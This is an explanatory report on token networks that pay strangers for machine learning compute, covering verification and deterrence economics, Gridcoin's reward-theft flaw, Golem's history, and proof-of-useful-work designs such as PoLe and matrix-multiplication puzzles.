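# The track record of token networks that pay for machine learning compute

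## What a network must do to buy machine learning work from strangers

A token network for machine learning is an online market that pays people in cryptocurrency to train or run AI models. Anyone with suitable hardware can usually join, and most participants are strangers to one another. The oldest such projects date from 2013 and bought general computing work. Since about 2019, several have concentrated on machine learning. The attraction, according to Lin and Zhang (2026) in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, is that designers' workstations, gamers' PCs and laboratories' graphics cards stand idle for much of the day, while most people get their AI from a few companies that have large data centres and set the prices and terms.

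Machine learning work is either training or inference. Training uses data to repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine what it does. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A training run is one long job in which each step builds on the last, so a faked contribution can spoil everyone else's work. Inference consists of many short, separate jobs, so a faked answer mostly harms the customer who made the request.

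### Blockchains, tokens and the people who earn them

These networks keep their accounts on a blockchain. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes a blockchain as a ledger with copies on many computers and entries grouped into blocks. Each block has a cryptographic link to the one before, so anyone can detect a change to an old entry. A token is a unit of cryptocurrency that a network issues and tracks on such a ledger. A network is permissionless if anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without approval.

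Bitcoin, which started in 2009, supplied the model for paying strangers. Its miners race to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects newly created coins. In the *Statement on Certain Proof-of-Work Mining Activities* (2025), staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission explain that the software fixes these rewards in advance and that miners cannot change them. Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, set the total at 21 million coins, with 10.5 million issued in the first four years and half as many in each later four-year period as in the one before, according to a message in the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *The Quotable Satoshi*. Emission means new tokens that a network pays out on a schedule like this one, whether or not a customer has paid.

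Machine learning networks kept the vocabulary and changed the work. A miner there earns tokens by doing what the network asks for, such as training or running a model. A validator scores the miners' work and so decides how emission divides among them. Either may have to put up stake, meaning tokens that a participant locks up to gain voting weight or as a deposit against misbehaviour. (On many ordinary blockchains, the law firm Dechert explains, stake makes a participant eligible to validate blocks, in return for new tokens and a share of fees.)

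### Proof, value and money

A network that buys machine learning work from strangers has to establish that a miner did the work, judge whether the work is worth anything, and find the money to pay for it. Doing one of these well helps very little with the others.

Bitcoin's network needs almost no extra computation to check that a miner has done the work. The miner must find an input that a hash, a function that scrambles data, turns into an output with a particular pattern. If the output had to end in 40 binary zeros, a miner would need about a trillion tries on average, and anyone else could confirm the answer in one. When results are this easy to check, the buyer can pay for satisfactory ones and refuse the rest, which is the solution *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) gives for such cases.

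Machine learning work is hard to verify. Lin and Zhang note that checking a model's answer takes about as much computation as producing it again, and two honest runs on different hardware can give slightly different results. Cryptographers can construct proofs that a computation ran correctly, but *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing* (Liu, Ma and Zhang, 2021) cites estimates that the overhead is a thousand to a billion times the computation of the task itself. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) still found that such proofs take orders of magnitude more computation than running a large model.

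Recording work on a blockchain does little to show that it was done. A ledger can store the claim that a miner trained a model for an hour and protect that entry from tampering, but Yaga and colleagues warn that there may be no way to determine whether an entry reflects events in the real world. Programmers call this the oracle problem. It matters here because the computing usually happens off the blockchain. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compares ten AI tokens, nine of which did all or most of their computing that way.

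Even work that has been verified may still be useless. A miner can do a month of honest work training a model that nobody wants. In an ordinary market, customers would stop paying for such work, but a network without customers needs another way to judge its value, usually a scoring rule. Bittensor, for example, has validators grade what miners produce. Nakamoto faced a similar problem when explaining why Bitcoin had no central bank to adjust its money supply, and admitted to knowing no way "for software to know the real world value of things". A scoring rule only estimates that value, and miners who are paid by score have a strong incentive to look for ways to raise their scores instead of doing the task well.

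The money to pay for the work can come from customers, as it does at Golem, an early market for idle computers, or from emission, the issuing of new tokens. Somebody bears the cost of emission, even though it looks free for the network that uses it.

### Who pays when nobody is buying

Suppose a network has 1,000 tokens that trade at $1 each, and its software creates 100 more for its miners. If people value the network the same as before, 1,100 tokens now share the same $1,000 of value, and each is worth about 91 cents. The miners have gained about $91, and the earlier holders have lost the same amount. *Engineering Economics in the Conflux Network* (2020), an account of another blockchain's finances, also treats block rewards as a transfer of wealth from existing holders to the miner, setting aside market-driven changes in price.

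Holders accept the dilution from new tokens because the price may still rise. Nakamoto argued that new coins need not lower the price if the number of users grows as fast as the supply, because demand from new users absorbs the coins. Miners have to pay for electricity in ordinary money, so they have to sell tokens, and the buyers expect others to want those tokens later. "It might make sense just to get some in case it catches on," Nakamoto wrote when releasing the first version of Bitcoin.

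Emission lets a network pay suppliers before it has any buyers, at the expense of the people who hold the token. This helps because buyers of computing have no use for a market with no machines in it, and machine owners won't run their cards for nothing while they wait for buyers. *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014) frames the underlying question as how the cost of a network's infrastructure is split between new adopters, who pay through the coin's appreciation, and users, who pay fees.

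Nakamoto expected fees to fund the network as emission shrank. A network that never reaches that point depends on its token's price. Yaga and colleagues describe how this can lead to a spiral in which rewards fall below the cost of power, miners leave for other coins, service slows, confidence drops and the price falls with it. As long as the price holds up, the network keeps paying whether or not anyone finds the work useful.

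### When honest work pays

Volunteer projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home used millions of home computers for scientific computing and paid their owners nothing. Volunteer computing still long used random spot checks against saboteurs. Lin and Zhang mention these checks, so their argument that nobody had a motive to cheat without payment is a little too strong. But payment plainly adds a motive, because a paid miner can run a small model, bill for a large one and keep the difference.

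If a check costs as much as the job, checking everything doubles the computing. The usual answer is to check a random sample and to make getting caught expensive. How large a sample? Liu and colleagues prove the condition in a few lines. Call the reward for a job R, the miner's deposit D, the cost of doing the job honestly c, and the chance of a check p. An honest miner earns R − c. A miner who does nothing and returns a made-up result keeps the reward with probability 1 − p, and with probability p gets no reward and loses the deposit too. The cheat's expected earnings are therefore

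(1 − p)R − pD, which equals R − p(R + D).

Honesty does at least as well when R − c is no smaller than that, and the R on each side cancels:

p(R + D) ≥ c.

The chance of catching a cheat, multiplied by everything the cheat would lose, must be at least what the cheat saves. R must also be at least c, or no honest miner will take part.

Suppose a job costs the miner 8 and pays 10. With no deposit, p must be at least 8/10, so the network has to check four jobs in five. At that rate, an honest miner earns 2 and a cheat can expect the same. If the network checked only half the jobs, the cheat could expect 5. A deposit of 30 raises what the cheat can lose from 10 to 40, which lowers the required p to 8/40, or one job in five. If a check also costs 8, the buyer's total bill per job is 16.4 without the deposit and 11.6 with it, for work that costs 8 to do. A trusted supplier needs no such surcharge,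 so a network of strangers has to make up the difference with cheaper hardware.

Requiring miners to lock up three times the reward for every job in progress excludes a student with one graphics card and no savings. Lin and Zhang propose using the miner's unpaid earnings as the deposit instead. The network holds each payment for, say, seven days, and a miner caught cheating forfeits everything still held. A busy miner has more unpaid earnings to lose, so the network can check a smaller share of its jobs. In their model, re-running about one job per established miner every three days is enough, however many jobs that miner handles.

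### What the formula leaves out

This condition applies only if every check on a faked job exposes it. If a check exposes a faked job only a fraction d of the time, p × d × (R + D) must be at least c. When d is one half, the network must check two jobs in five instead of one in five to deter the miner with a deposit of 30. Without a deposit, p would have to be 1.6, so even checking every job (p = 1) would not deter the miner. Serious designs can have detection rates this low. *SEDULity* (2025) proposes a blockchain that runs on training work, in which a miner may train some stages of a task and fake the rest. A check on a faked stage has only an even chance of exposing some kinds of fake.

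Checks can also wrongly accuse honest miners, because honest machines can return different results for the same work. Lin and Zhang show that if honest miners will tolerate losing 1% of their income to false accusations, and checks catch 90% of cheats, the false-accusation rate must be no higher than 0.9%. At 1%, no checking rate both deters cheats and keeps honest miners, even with a bigger network or a longer wait for payment. It is unclear whether real checks meet this standard. Lin and Zhang sent 31 experimental requests to a live network, and the 16 that used deterministic settings returned identical text within each model. But every request ran under the label of a single type of graphics card, so the test did not show whether results also match across mixed hardware, where honest results are more likely to differ.

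Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. The formula assumes that a caught cheat loses both the reward and the whole deposit, but many designs take less. Shang and colleagues study services that pay on delivery, before any check, so a caught cheat loses only the deposit. In the example above, p would then have to be 8/30, a little over a quarter. They also found that if each offence costs a fixed share of the remaining deposit, the fines shrink, and a rule that deters the first offence can fail to deter the tenth. If that share is a fifth, the fines on a deposit of 30 run 6, then 4.8, then 3.84, while the cheat saves 8 on every job.

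Shang and colleagues also examined the design in *EigenAI* (2026), in which a committee re-runs a disputed inference, a two-thirds vote can convict, and the challengers and verifiers share the forfeited stake. *EigenAI* states that cheating loses money at "any reasonable challenge probability", but Shang and colleagues calculate that persistent cheating would beat honest work by 5.4% to 8.2%. Their figure comes from a model in which the deposit only just passes the one-job test, and nobody has observed such cheating, but the rule of thumb is less safe than it looks.

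The algebra also doesn't establish who the miner is. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, named the practice of one party posing as many. Suppose a network sends each job to three miners and accepts the majority answer. If one person controls all three, they can all return the same false answer, and repeating the job provides no check. Identities on a blockchain are cryptographic keys, and anyone can generate as many as they like. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under conditions that no large network could meet, such as all participants having nearly equal resources and everyone testing all identities at the same moment.

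A network can require stake or computing power for each identity, so a hundred false names cost a hundred times as much as one. This limits poor attackers far more than rich ones. It also helps with punishment, since a miner who gets caught and has no deposit to lose can come back the next day under a new name.

Finally, Liu and colleagues assume a trusted checker, but a permissionless network has to recruit its checkers from the same strangers who do the work. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) gives an example from object detection, where the easiest answer is that the picture contains no object. If the worker and the checker both return that answer without looking, their answers match and both get paid. Each does well by cheating as long as the other cheats, so they can collude without ever communicating. Fines and bounties can break up this collusion,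 and *Outsourcing Computation* proposes a large reward for whichever party betrays the other and tells the truth. That remedy fails when one party runs both the worker and the checker, because neither will betray the other.

### Telling a useful network from a busy one

A rising token price is poor evidence that a network works. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 lifted AI-related tokens by as much as 41% beyond their normal returns within two weeks, according to research that Mafrur cites, though none of those networks had made ChatGPT. Counts of miners or machines are not much better evidence, because token emissions attract both whether or not the network has customers.

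A more useful test is whether the network produced a model or service used by people who would want it even without tokens attached. The next question is what that output cost, counting both fees and the market value of emitted tokens, since a model that anyone could have trained for less on rented machines is a weak argument for the method. It also matters whether the money came from customers' fees, which show that someone valued the work, or from diluting token holders, which shows only that someone hoped it would be valuable. The last question is how participants gamed the reward, and how much of the payout went to them before the designers closed the gap.

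The last test is who controlled the network. Yaga and colleagues call it a misconception that nobody controls a blockchain. In 2013, they note, a flawed software release split Bitcoin's ledger into two competing versions, and its developers chose which one survived. Lin and Zhang break control into four powers: owning the hardware, writing the record, judging the work and releasing the payment. An operator can give up any one of these and keep the rest. On BeeNet, the live service they tested, outside owners contribute graphics cards but the operator still runs the audits, according to the operator's documents.

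## Gridcoin and Golem, the first payments for idle computers

Scientists used volunteers' computers long before anyone offered to pay for them. Folding@home, which uses them to simulate how proteins fold and move, started at Stanford University in 2000. In 2002 the University of California, Berkeley, released BOINC, a platform that lets any research group run its own calculations on volunteers' computers. The group runs a server that splits a problem into small jobs. Volunteers' computers fetch the jobs and send back answers, which the server checks before awarding credit. Credit can't be spent, but it lets users and teams compete.

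Gridcoin, which started in 2013, pays cryptocurrency to people who earn BOINC credit by running scientific computations. Since a redesign in 2015, participants have won the right to add a block to its blockchain largely through the coins they hold, and those with recent BOINC credit collect a much larger reward for adding one. The scientific computations do not secure the blockchain. Primecoin, another coin from 2013, tried to make the mining puzzle itself useful.

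### From credit to coins

The conversion works as follows, according to Grothe, Niemann and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking and Fixing Gridcoin*, a security analysis from Ruhr University Bochum. The software starts from a participant's recent average credit, in which old work loses half its weight every week. It then works out the participant's share of each approved project:

share = own recent credit ÷ (Gridcoin team's recent credit × number of approved projects)

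These shares add up across projects. The network adjusts the pay rate so that research rewards come to about 50,000 coins per 1,000 blocks, which took roughly a day in mid-2016. With 20 approved projects, someone who does 1% of the team's work on one of them gets 1/2,000 of the total, or 25 coins. The coins build up until the participant next adds a block.

This arrangement let Gridcoin avoid two hard problems, because the research group's server checks the work and the scientists decide what is worth computing. The scientists pay nothing because the money comes from emission.

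In exchange, Gridcoin had to trust some administrators. Anyone running a BOINC project could award whatever credit they liked, and whoever ran the statistics site that Gridcoin's software consulted could change any user's total. Moving the checks onto the blockchain was hardly an option. Storing one day of SETI@home's jobs and results for everyone to verify would have taken about 670 gigabytes. (The paper prints a figure a thousand times larger, but its own inputs give this one.)

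By October 2016, Gridcoin users had done about 5% of all the work in BOINC's history. That is a respectable contribution, but it overstates the effect of the payments if some of those users would have run BOINC anyway.

### Stealing another volunteer's work

To collect a reward, a Gridcoin participant had to prove ownership of a BOINC account. The proof combined the account's email address, a private BOINC identifier and the hash of the latest block. Gridcoin scrambled these without a secret key and published the result in the block, so anyone could download the blockchain and unscramble it. Grothe and colleagues did so and recovered 2,709 email addresses with their identifiers. With only an address and its identifier, a thief could make a new proof and claim the owner's reward.

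They tested the theft on their own machines. One virtual machine did research for SETI@home, while a second ran an altered Gridcoin program and did no research. Over about three weeks, the network accepted nine blocks from the second machine and paid it 72.4 coins for the first machine's work. Because the research was real, checking it could not have exposed the fraud. Nobody could tell from the blockchain whether others had already stolen coins this way, because honest users also change their payment addresses.

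The researchers proposed a repair using digital signatures. Each participant would register a public key alongside their BOINC identity and sign every block with the matching private key, which never appears on the blockchain. BOINC itself would need no changes. The researchers reported all this in September 2016, but Gridcoin's developers implemented the repair incorrectly, introduced new holes and stopped replying. The version users had to run in August 2017 was still vulnerable. After the researchers presented the attack that month, other Gridcoin developers contacted them and promised to fix the vulnerability in the next release. New versions of Gridcoin were still coming out in 2025.

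### A million volunteers, unpaid

Folding@home shows how much computing people will donate. It began simulating the proteins of the COVID-19 virus in late February 2020, and within a month the number of volunteers rose from 30,000 to more than a million, according to *The Future of Scientific Compute is Decentralized*, a post by Gorkii for Salad, a company that rents out gamers' graphics cards. The project peaked on April 12 at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, about five times the speed of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer. Folding@home awarded points and ran leaderboards but paid nothing. Research on more than 400 active participants found that most wanted to help scientists or had a personal connection to a disease.

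So a popular cause can recruit computers on a huge scale without a token, but it took a pandemic to produce this surge. Golem set out to serve people who can't count on a million volunteers, such as a designer who needs a furniture catalogue rendered by Friday.

### Golem's sale and its promises

Golem, a Polish project, aimed to let anyone rent out a computer over the internet and be paid in Golem's own token, then called GNT. *Golem Raises $8.6 Million in 29 Minutes* (Mizrahi, 2016) reported the pitch as an "Airbnb for computers". *Meet Golem, the crowdsourced supercomputer that just raised $8.6 million* (SiliconANGLE, 2016) described the goal as supercomputer-scale power for scientific discovery and artificial intelligence.

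Golem's token sale opened on November 11, 2016. According to Golem Network's *The Golem Crowdfunding*, it passed its minimum in the first minute and sold out in 29 minutes. Buyers paid 820,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, then worth about $8.6 million. Under the terms in Golem Network's *Golem Crowdfunding Starts November 11*, the company and team kept 18% of the tokens, and nobody could ever create more. Golem therefore had no emission, so a provider (its word for a miner) earned only when a customer paid, unless the company offered a subsidy.

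Golem's plan had four stages, named Brass, Clay, Stone and Iron. Clay was to open the network to outside developers and demonstrate machine learning and computational chemistry, according to CryptoSlate's *An Introduction to Golem*. It was due 6 to 15 months after the token sale, and Messari, a crypto research firm, noted that the date had passed with no new one set. Stone was due in November 2018.

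Brass reached Ethereum's mainnet, the live network where tokens have value, in April 2018. It could only rent out ordinary processors to render images from Blender, a free 3D graphics program. "You always underestimate how difficult it is," founder Julian Zawistowski said in CoinDesk's *Golem Arrives*. A later version, described in Golem Network's *Brass Golem Beta 0.18.0*, added support for graphics cards, at first only Nvidia cards on Linux.

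Golem's network grew from 7,565 nodes on April 11, 2018, to 10,728 on May 28, according to *Golem Project statistics #2*, by a user who downloaded Golem's own statistics every week. These figures count computers running the software, many of which may have had no work.

### How a customer checked a picture

Rendering simulates how light travels through a scene. More samples per pixel give a cleaner picture but take longer, so the obvious way for a provider to cheat is to use too few samples and smooth over the grain. Golem's defence was to have the customer's computer re-render a few random areas and compare them with what the provider had sent. *Verification of rendering results in Blender*, by Dzięcioł, Foniok and colleagues, describes this method and illustrates it with three areas.

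Two computers never produce exactly the same pixels, even when neither owner cheats, so the team decided to accept any difference a person couldn't see. To automate that check, they made about 7.5 million pairs of image fragments, some deliberately spoiled, and trained a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to measurements such as colour and edges. They wanted it to reject no more than 1% of honest work.

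The tree did much worse on undersampled, blurred, smoothed and sharpened pictures than on pictures with other defects. Missing undersampling matters because it is the cheat that saves the provider money. The team suspected that its labels were too strict and that many of the missed defects were barely visible, in which case the customer had lost little. Even with a perfect comparison, a provider who skimps on half the picture passes three random checks about one time in eight.

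Most programs don't produce a picture to inspect, so when Golem opened to more general programs in autumn 2019, it introduced "verification by redundancy", which gives the same job to more than one provider and compares the answers. This multiplies the price of each job and is open to Sybil attacks.

The remaining safeguard was reputation. Dzięcioł and colleagues had already listed it as one of Golem's two safeguards during the Brass period, reasoning that a provider with a good record is less likely to cheat. Golem Network published the foundations of a reputation system in December 2023 and released an experimental version in February 2024. A tool that steered jobs towards the best-performing providers followed in March.

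### Why model training did not fit

Golem Factory's early notes on possible applications, *golem-usecases* (2017), ruled out training one neural network across many providers because the connections between them were too slow. The notes proposed hyperparameter search, which means trying different values for the settings that training does not adjust. Golem Network's *Teach your Golem how to learn* gives the example of choosing how many neurons a small network should have. Each provider trains a complete network with different settings, and the customer's computer uses the scores to decide what to try next.

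The notes also describe a clever way to check such training. After each round, the provider sends the customer a hash of the model's state, so it can't change that state later without detection. The customer's software decides only after receiving the hash whether the provider must save the state, so the provider can't know in advance which rounds are safe to fake. At the end, the customer reloads the saved states, repeats those rounds and compares a small selection of the resulting parameters, allowing for slight differences between machines.

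One problem was that the customer would see the finished model before paying, and could reject it but still keep it. The developers suggested a customer deposit that an outside referee could destroy. None of this got beyond a prototype, which did not yet support graphics cards or account for differences between machines. The notes were last updated in December 2018.

The obstacle to training one model across many home computers is the amount of data they must exchange. A SETI@home job was a 350-kilobyte download, and the result was about one kilobyte. The volunteer's computer didn't need to communicate with anything in between, and if it went offline, the server could give the job to someone else. In the simplest form of shared training, every machine sends out an update after every step, which is two gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each. A home connection that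 uploads 20 megabits per second needs more than 13 minutes to send that. Training takes thousands of steps, and at each one all the other machines wait for the slowest.

Later projects cut this traffic drastically, but Golem did not. In 2024, a table in Golem Network's *Democratizing Open-Source AI Development for Every Visionary* still listed training across internet-connected machines as "unavailable". The network could offer training on one machine with several graphics cards or on machines inside one data centre. anshuman73's hackathon entry, *DeML Golem*, combined models trained by separate providers, but it used MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset of handwritten digits.

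### The origins of life, at half price

According to IQ.wiki's *Golem Network*, Golem replaced its software with a rewritten protocol, Yagna, in 2021, after exchanging its GNT token for a new one, GLM. Chemists at the company Allchemy soon used Yagna to study which molecules could have formed on the early Earth. They started from nine simple substances, applied more than 4,000 reaction rules, and repeatedly fed the products back in to create new generations of molecules. The job suited Yagna because each generation could be split into a vast number of reactions for separate machines to work out.

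Hundreds of computers calculated more than 11 billion reactions, of which 4.9 billion looked plausible, according to Axios' *Science taps blockchains to understand origins of life on Earth* (2024). Blockworks' *Researchers use blockchain network to simulate the dawn of life on Earth* reports that the providers supplied 20,000 processor cores and earned 82,000 GLM, then worth about $38,000. The chemists estimated that a conventional cloud would have charged $80,000. The results appeared in the journal *Chem* in January 2024.

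This is good evidence that Golem worked, and the best there is, but it is much weaker evidence of demand. Golem Network's *Golem employed to explore the origins of life* explains that a grant from Golem Factory covered the computing and that the company's engineers adapted the chemists' algorithm to the network. The $38,000 does not include the engineers' time.

### AI products and a large treasury

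Golem began working seriously on AI after ChatGPT's release. Golem Network's timeline lists a proof of concept for the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2023. In 2024 it lists a partnership with GamerHash AI to supply graphics cards and a service called Golem-Workers for renting processors and graphics cards. Modelserve, built by an outside team, ran inference for customers. The timeline runs to 2026 and includes no notable model trained or served on the network.

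Golem does not appear to have published totals for jobs or fees, so it is hard to establish how much paid work it has handled. Its public dashboard charts how many providers were computing at the same time over the past 30 days.

A lucky investment in ether, rather than fees or token emission, has paid for Golem's development. The company takes no commission from providers, and it can afford low demand because it kept much of its ether while the price rose from about $10 to about $3,000. In mid-2024 it moved more than $100 million of ether to exchanges within a month, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum ICO-Era Stalwart Golem Sent $100M Ether to Exchanges* (2024). The Daily Hodl (2024) reported that it still held 127,634 ether, worth about $381 million.

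In January 2026 Golem partnered with Salad, which had real customers. Salad planned to copy part of its commercial workload onto Golem to see whether the network could handle it (Chainwire, 2026). The integration ended on March 20, according to a notice Salad attached to the project's code. Golem's other work in 2026 has included a security review of the provider software and Arkiv, a data-storage layer for Ethereum that is largely unrelated to renting out computers.

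### Was Golem just too early?

Golem's defenders have a fair case. The team was presenting the idea at conferences in 2014 and had a working market in 2018, when few people outside research laboratories needed to rent a graphics card. Demand for AI hardware surged only after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, six years after Golem's token sale. The software worked as claimed for rendering and chemistry. Because Golem had no newly issued tokens to hand out, it never paid crowds of providers for work that nobody wanted.

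Bad timing explains the years before 2023 better than the years since. When the shortage came, Golem had money and a network, but it didn't begin beta-testing graphics card rental until January 2024. Salad had spent eight years building a business on gamers' idle cards, using ordinary payments instead of a token. By 2026 it had 60,000 machines active each day, according to its chief executive, Miles, in *RNP-023 Approved*. Salad decided that year to move its payments to a token, and chose the one issued by Render, a rival network.

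## Attempts to replace mining puzzles with useful computation

Gridcoin's scientific work did nothing to secure its blockchain. Proof of useful work is more ambitious, because the computation that secures the blockchain must also have another use. The idea is older than Bitcoin. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed deterring spam by making people solve a small puzzle before sending an email, and wrote that it would be "exciting" to find a puzzle that "serves some additional purpose". *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) recounts the long search for such a puzzle. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote in 2019 that proof of useful work was "probably not feasible", and Ethereum later gave up mining.

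Replacing mining puzzles with useful computation would be very valuable because Bitcoin mining uses about as much electricity as Poland, according to *SEDULity*, and the guesses miners make have no other use.

### What a mining puzzle must do

Anyone who could solve the mining puzzle first whenever they wanted could rewrite recent ledger entries and spend the same coins twice, so the puzzle has to meet some difficult requirements.

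Every computer on the network checks every block, so checking must take little computation. The puzzle's difficulty must also be adjustable, so that blocks keep arriving at a steady rate as machines join and leave. Bitcoin's target is one block every ten minutes, and each extra leading zero bit required in a block's hash doubles the expected work.

The puzzle must also prevent miners from preparing answers in advance. Bitcoin's hash covers the previous block, so nobody can begin before that block exists. It also covers the miner's proposed block, including the address that receives the reward, so someone who copies the answer can't claim the reward.

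Finally, mining has to work like a lottery in which every attempt has the same tiny chance of winning, so a miner who has failed for an hour is no closer to success than one who has just started. A miner with 20% of the computing power then wins about 20% of the blocks. If mining were a race instead, the owner of the fastest machine would win nearly every time and control the ledger.

### Why training makes a poor puzzle

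Training a neural network resembles a mining puzzle in that it can take days, while measuring the result's accuracy takes seconds. But a fair measurement needs test questions that the miner has not seen. Somebody has to withhold them until miners have submitted their models, and a person who joins the network a year later can't check that this happened.

Another approach is to check that the training happened, whatever the quality of the result. One early scheme re-ran parts of the training from saved states, much as Golem's developers had proposed. Other researchers then found a way to produce records that passed the check for much less computing than honest training, as *SEDULity* reports. (Gensyn later took on a version of this problem for training that a customer has bought.)

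Setting the difficulty is even harder, because nobody knows in advance how much computing it will take to raise a model's accuracy on a new dataset from 94% to 95%, or whether any amount will do it. Some miners may also have a head start because they already have a suitable model from an earlier job.

Training also fails as a lottery, because each step builds on the last. *SEDULity* gives the example of five miners with 20 units of computing power each. With hash puzzles, an attacker needs more than 100 units to add blocks faster than all five together. If the five miners instead train the same model and the first to finish wins, four of the five models are wasted. Blocks then arrive only as fast as one miner can train, so an attacker needs just over 20 units. Adding miners increases the waste without making the network safer.

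Bitcoin's software generates its puzzle from the ledger, but a useful task has to come from someone who wants the answer. If anyone can post a task, a miner can post one it has already solved, submit the answer and collect the new coins. Charging a fee for each task doesn't prevent this if the fee goes to whoever solves it, because the miner gets its own money back. Software could generate random tasks instead, but nobody would want the answers. An approved list of customers would prevent the fraud, but a trusted party would then decide who may use the network.

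### Prime numbers and a withdrawn claim

Primecoin, which a pseudonymous developer called Sunny King launched in 2013, was the first such system to run with real money. Its miners search for chains of prime numbers. In one kind of chain, each prime is twice the previous one plus one, as in 2, 5, 11, 23, 47. Primecoin's chains start from far larger numbers, and the number just before or after the first prime must be a multiple of the block's hash, so miners can't find chains in advance.

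Primecoin's search for chains of prime numbers works well as a mining puzzle because testing whether a number is prime is quick, longer chains are harder to find, and one failed candidate has no effect on the next. It is weaker as useful computation. The chains interest some mathematicians, but nobody requested them, and miners can't substitute a problem that someone would pay to have solved.

In 2017 the cryptographer Marshall Ball and three co-authors first formalized the general idea in *Proofs of Useful Work*. They built puzzles from well-studied problems such as orthogonal vectors, the problem of determining whether a large collection of lists of zeros and ones includes two lists that never have a one in the same position. Miners could choose which instance to solve, but, as Komargodski and colleagues explain, they had to solve many instances to prove they had solved one.

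Reviewers also noticed that a trivial scheme satisfied the paper's definition of useful work: a miner could solve a useful problem and then separately solve an ordinary hash puzzle. Suppose each takes an hour. An honest miner would spend two hours for the same chance at a reward that a miner who skips the useful problem gets in one. Competition would soon leave only the miners who skip it. Ball and co-authors dropped their claims about usefulness from the next version.

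### Training as a contest

Several groups tried to turn neural network training into a mining puzzle in 2019 and 2020. Coin.AI, by Baldominos and Saez, accepted a block once its miner had trained a model to a required accuracy. The block's hash determined the model's architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers) so that miners could not prepare in advance. An architecture picked by a hash is unlikely to suit the data, and *SEDULity* concludes that this method severely harms both the model and the efficiency of training. The required accuracy also fell over time until somebody reached it, which kept blocks coming but allowed worse models.

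The line of research behind DLBC began with a two-phase contest. In the first phase, miners train models and publish only a hash of each one, so they cannot change the models later. The test data is then released, and miners reveal their models for ranking. DLBC extended this approach to several tasks at once, ranked the tasks by difficulty, and hid watermarks in the models to discourage theft.

Lan, Liu and Li (2020), in *Proof of Learning (PoLe)*, describe the procedure in most detail. It works as follows:

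1. A customer posts encrypted training data, an architecture, a minimum accuracy on the training data, a time limit and a reward. The reward goes into a holding account, and the customer keeps the test data private.
2. Each idle miner takes the task that offers the most reward per unit of time. The task list is part of the last block, so all miners should choose the same one.
3. The miner uses the previous block's hash to generate an extra layer, the secure mapping layer, and places it in front of the network. This layer transforms the data in a way that nobody could have predicted before that block existed, so a model trained earlier is of little use.
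4. The miner trains until the model reaches the minimum accuracy, then broadcasts it in a proposed block.
5. Once models start to arrive, the customer releases the test data, which closes the contest.
6. Miners rank the models by accuracy on the test data and check the best one. They rebuild the extra layer, confirm the accuracy and make sure that the block's timestamp is earlier than that of the test data. The winner's block joins the chain and its owner collects the reward.

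The extra layer is a neat answer to the problem of preparation, and Lan and colleagues found that it cost little accuracy. (They are less clear about who wins. Their algorithm picks the model with the highest test accuracy, but their description gives the prize to the first valid block if miners finish within the time limit.)

This design gives the customer too much control over the contest. A customer who also mines could give its own miner the test data early, wait for that miner's block, and then close the contest. It could put the rigged task at the top of everyone's task list by offering an enormous reward, which its own miner would then collect. Signed timestamps don't prevent this, because the customer signs them.

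Lan and colleagues also considered what happens when there are no customers. The network would then commission training tasks solely to produce blocks, wasting computation as ordinary mining does, but on training neural networks instead of computing hashes.

Coin.AI, DLBC and PoLe remained research designs and never became working networks with real money at stake. *SEDULity*, published in December 2025, is also still a research design, but it fixes some of their faults. Its miners train parts of different models instead of competing to finish the same one, which avoids most of the duplicated effort. It restores the lottery by giving miners some chance of producing a block with each piece of training. The miner's proposed block also affects the training calculation, which ties the work to that block. The paper's proof that honest training pays best depends on choosing the right settings,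 and the evidence so far comes from simulations.

### A puzzle inside matrix multiplication

Training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers to make a third. Komargodski and colleagues built their puzzle from that operation instead of a whole training run. A miner multiplies any two matrices it chooses, and the same work gives it chances to win the mining reward.

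Call the matrices A and B. The miner hashes them together with fresh data from the blockchain and uses the result to generate two matrices of random-looking noise, E and F. It then computes

(A + E) × (B + F)

and recovers the answer it wanted by subtracting A × F and E × (B + F). Single numbers show the idea. If A is 3, B is 5, E is 2 and F is 4, the noisy product is 5 × 9 = 45. Subtracting 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × 9 = 18 leaves 15, which is 3 × 5.

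The noise prevents a miner from choosing matrices whose product it already knows. But removing ordinary random noise from the result takes two more full multiplications, so an honest miner would do three times as many as a cheat who doesn't need the answer.

The solution is to use noise with a simple hidden structure. Each noise matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If the full matrices are n by n and the thin ones are r columns wide, multiplying a full matrix by a thin one takes about n² × r operations, compared with n³ for two full matrices. With n at 8,192 and r at 64, that is 128 times fewer operations, so removing the noise takes relatively little computation.

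The simple structure also lets a miner cheat by setting A and B to zero, leaving only E × F, which is quick to compute. Komargodski and colleagues therefore take the lottery tickets from the intermediate results. A computer can multiply large matrices in small square blocks, adding each new block product to a running total. The miner hashes each of those totals, and any one of them can win. In the example above, one multiplication produces 128 × 128 × 128 tickets, or about 2.1 million.

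This meets the requirements that training does not meet. The tickets are fresh and nearly independent, the network can set the odds of winning as finely as needed, and only winning tickets need checking. Security depends on an unproved conjecture that nobody can compute all the running totals much faster than by doing the whole multiplication.

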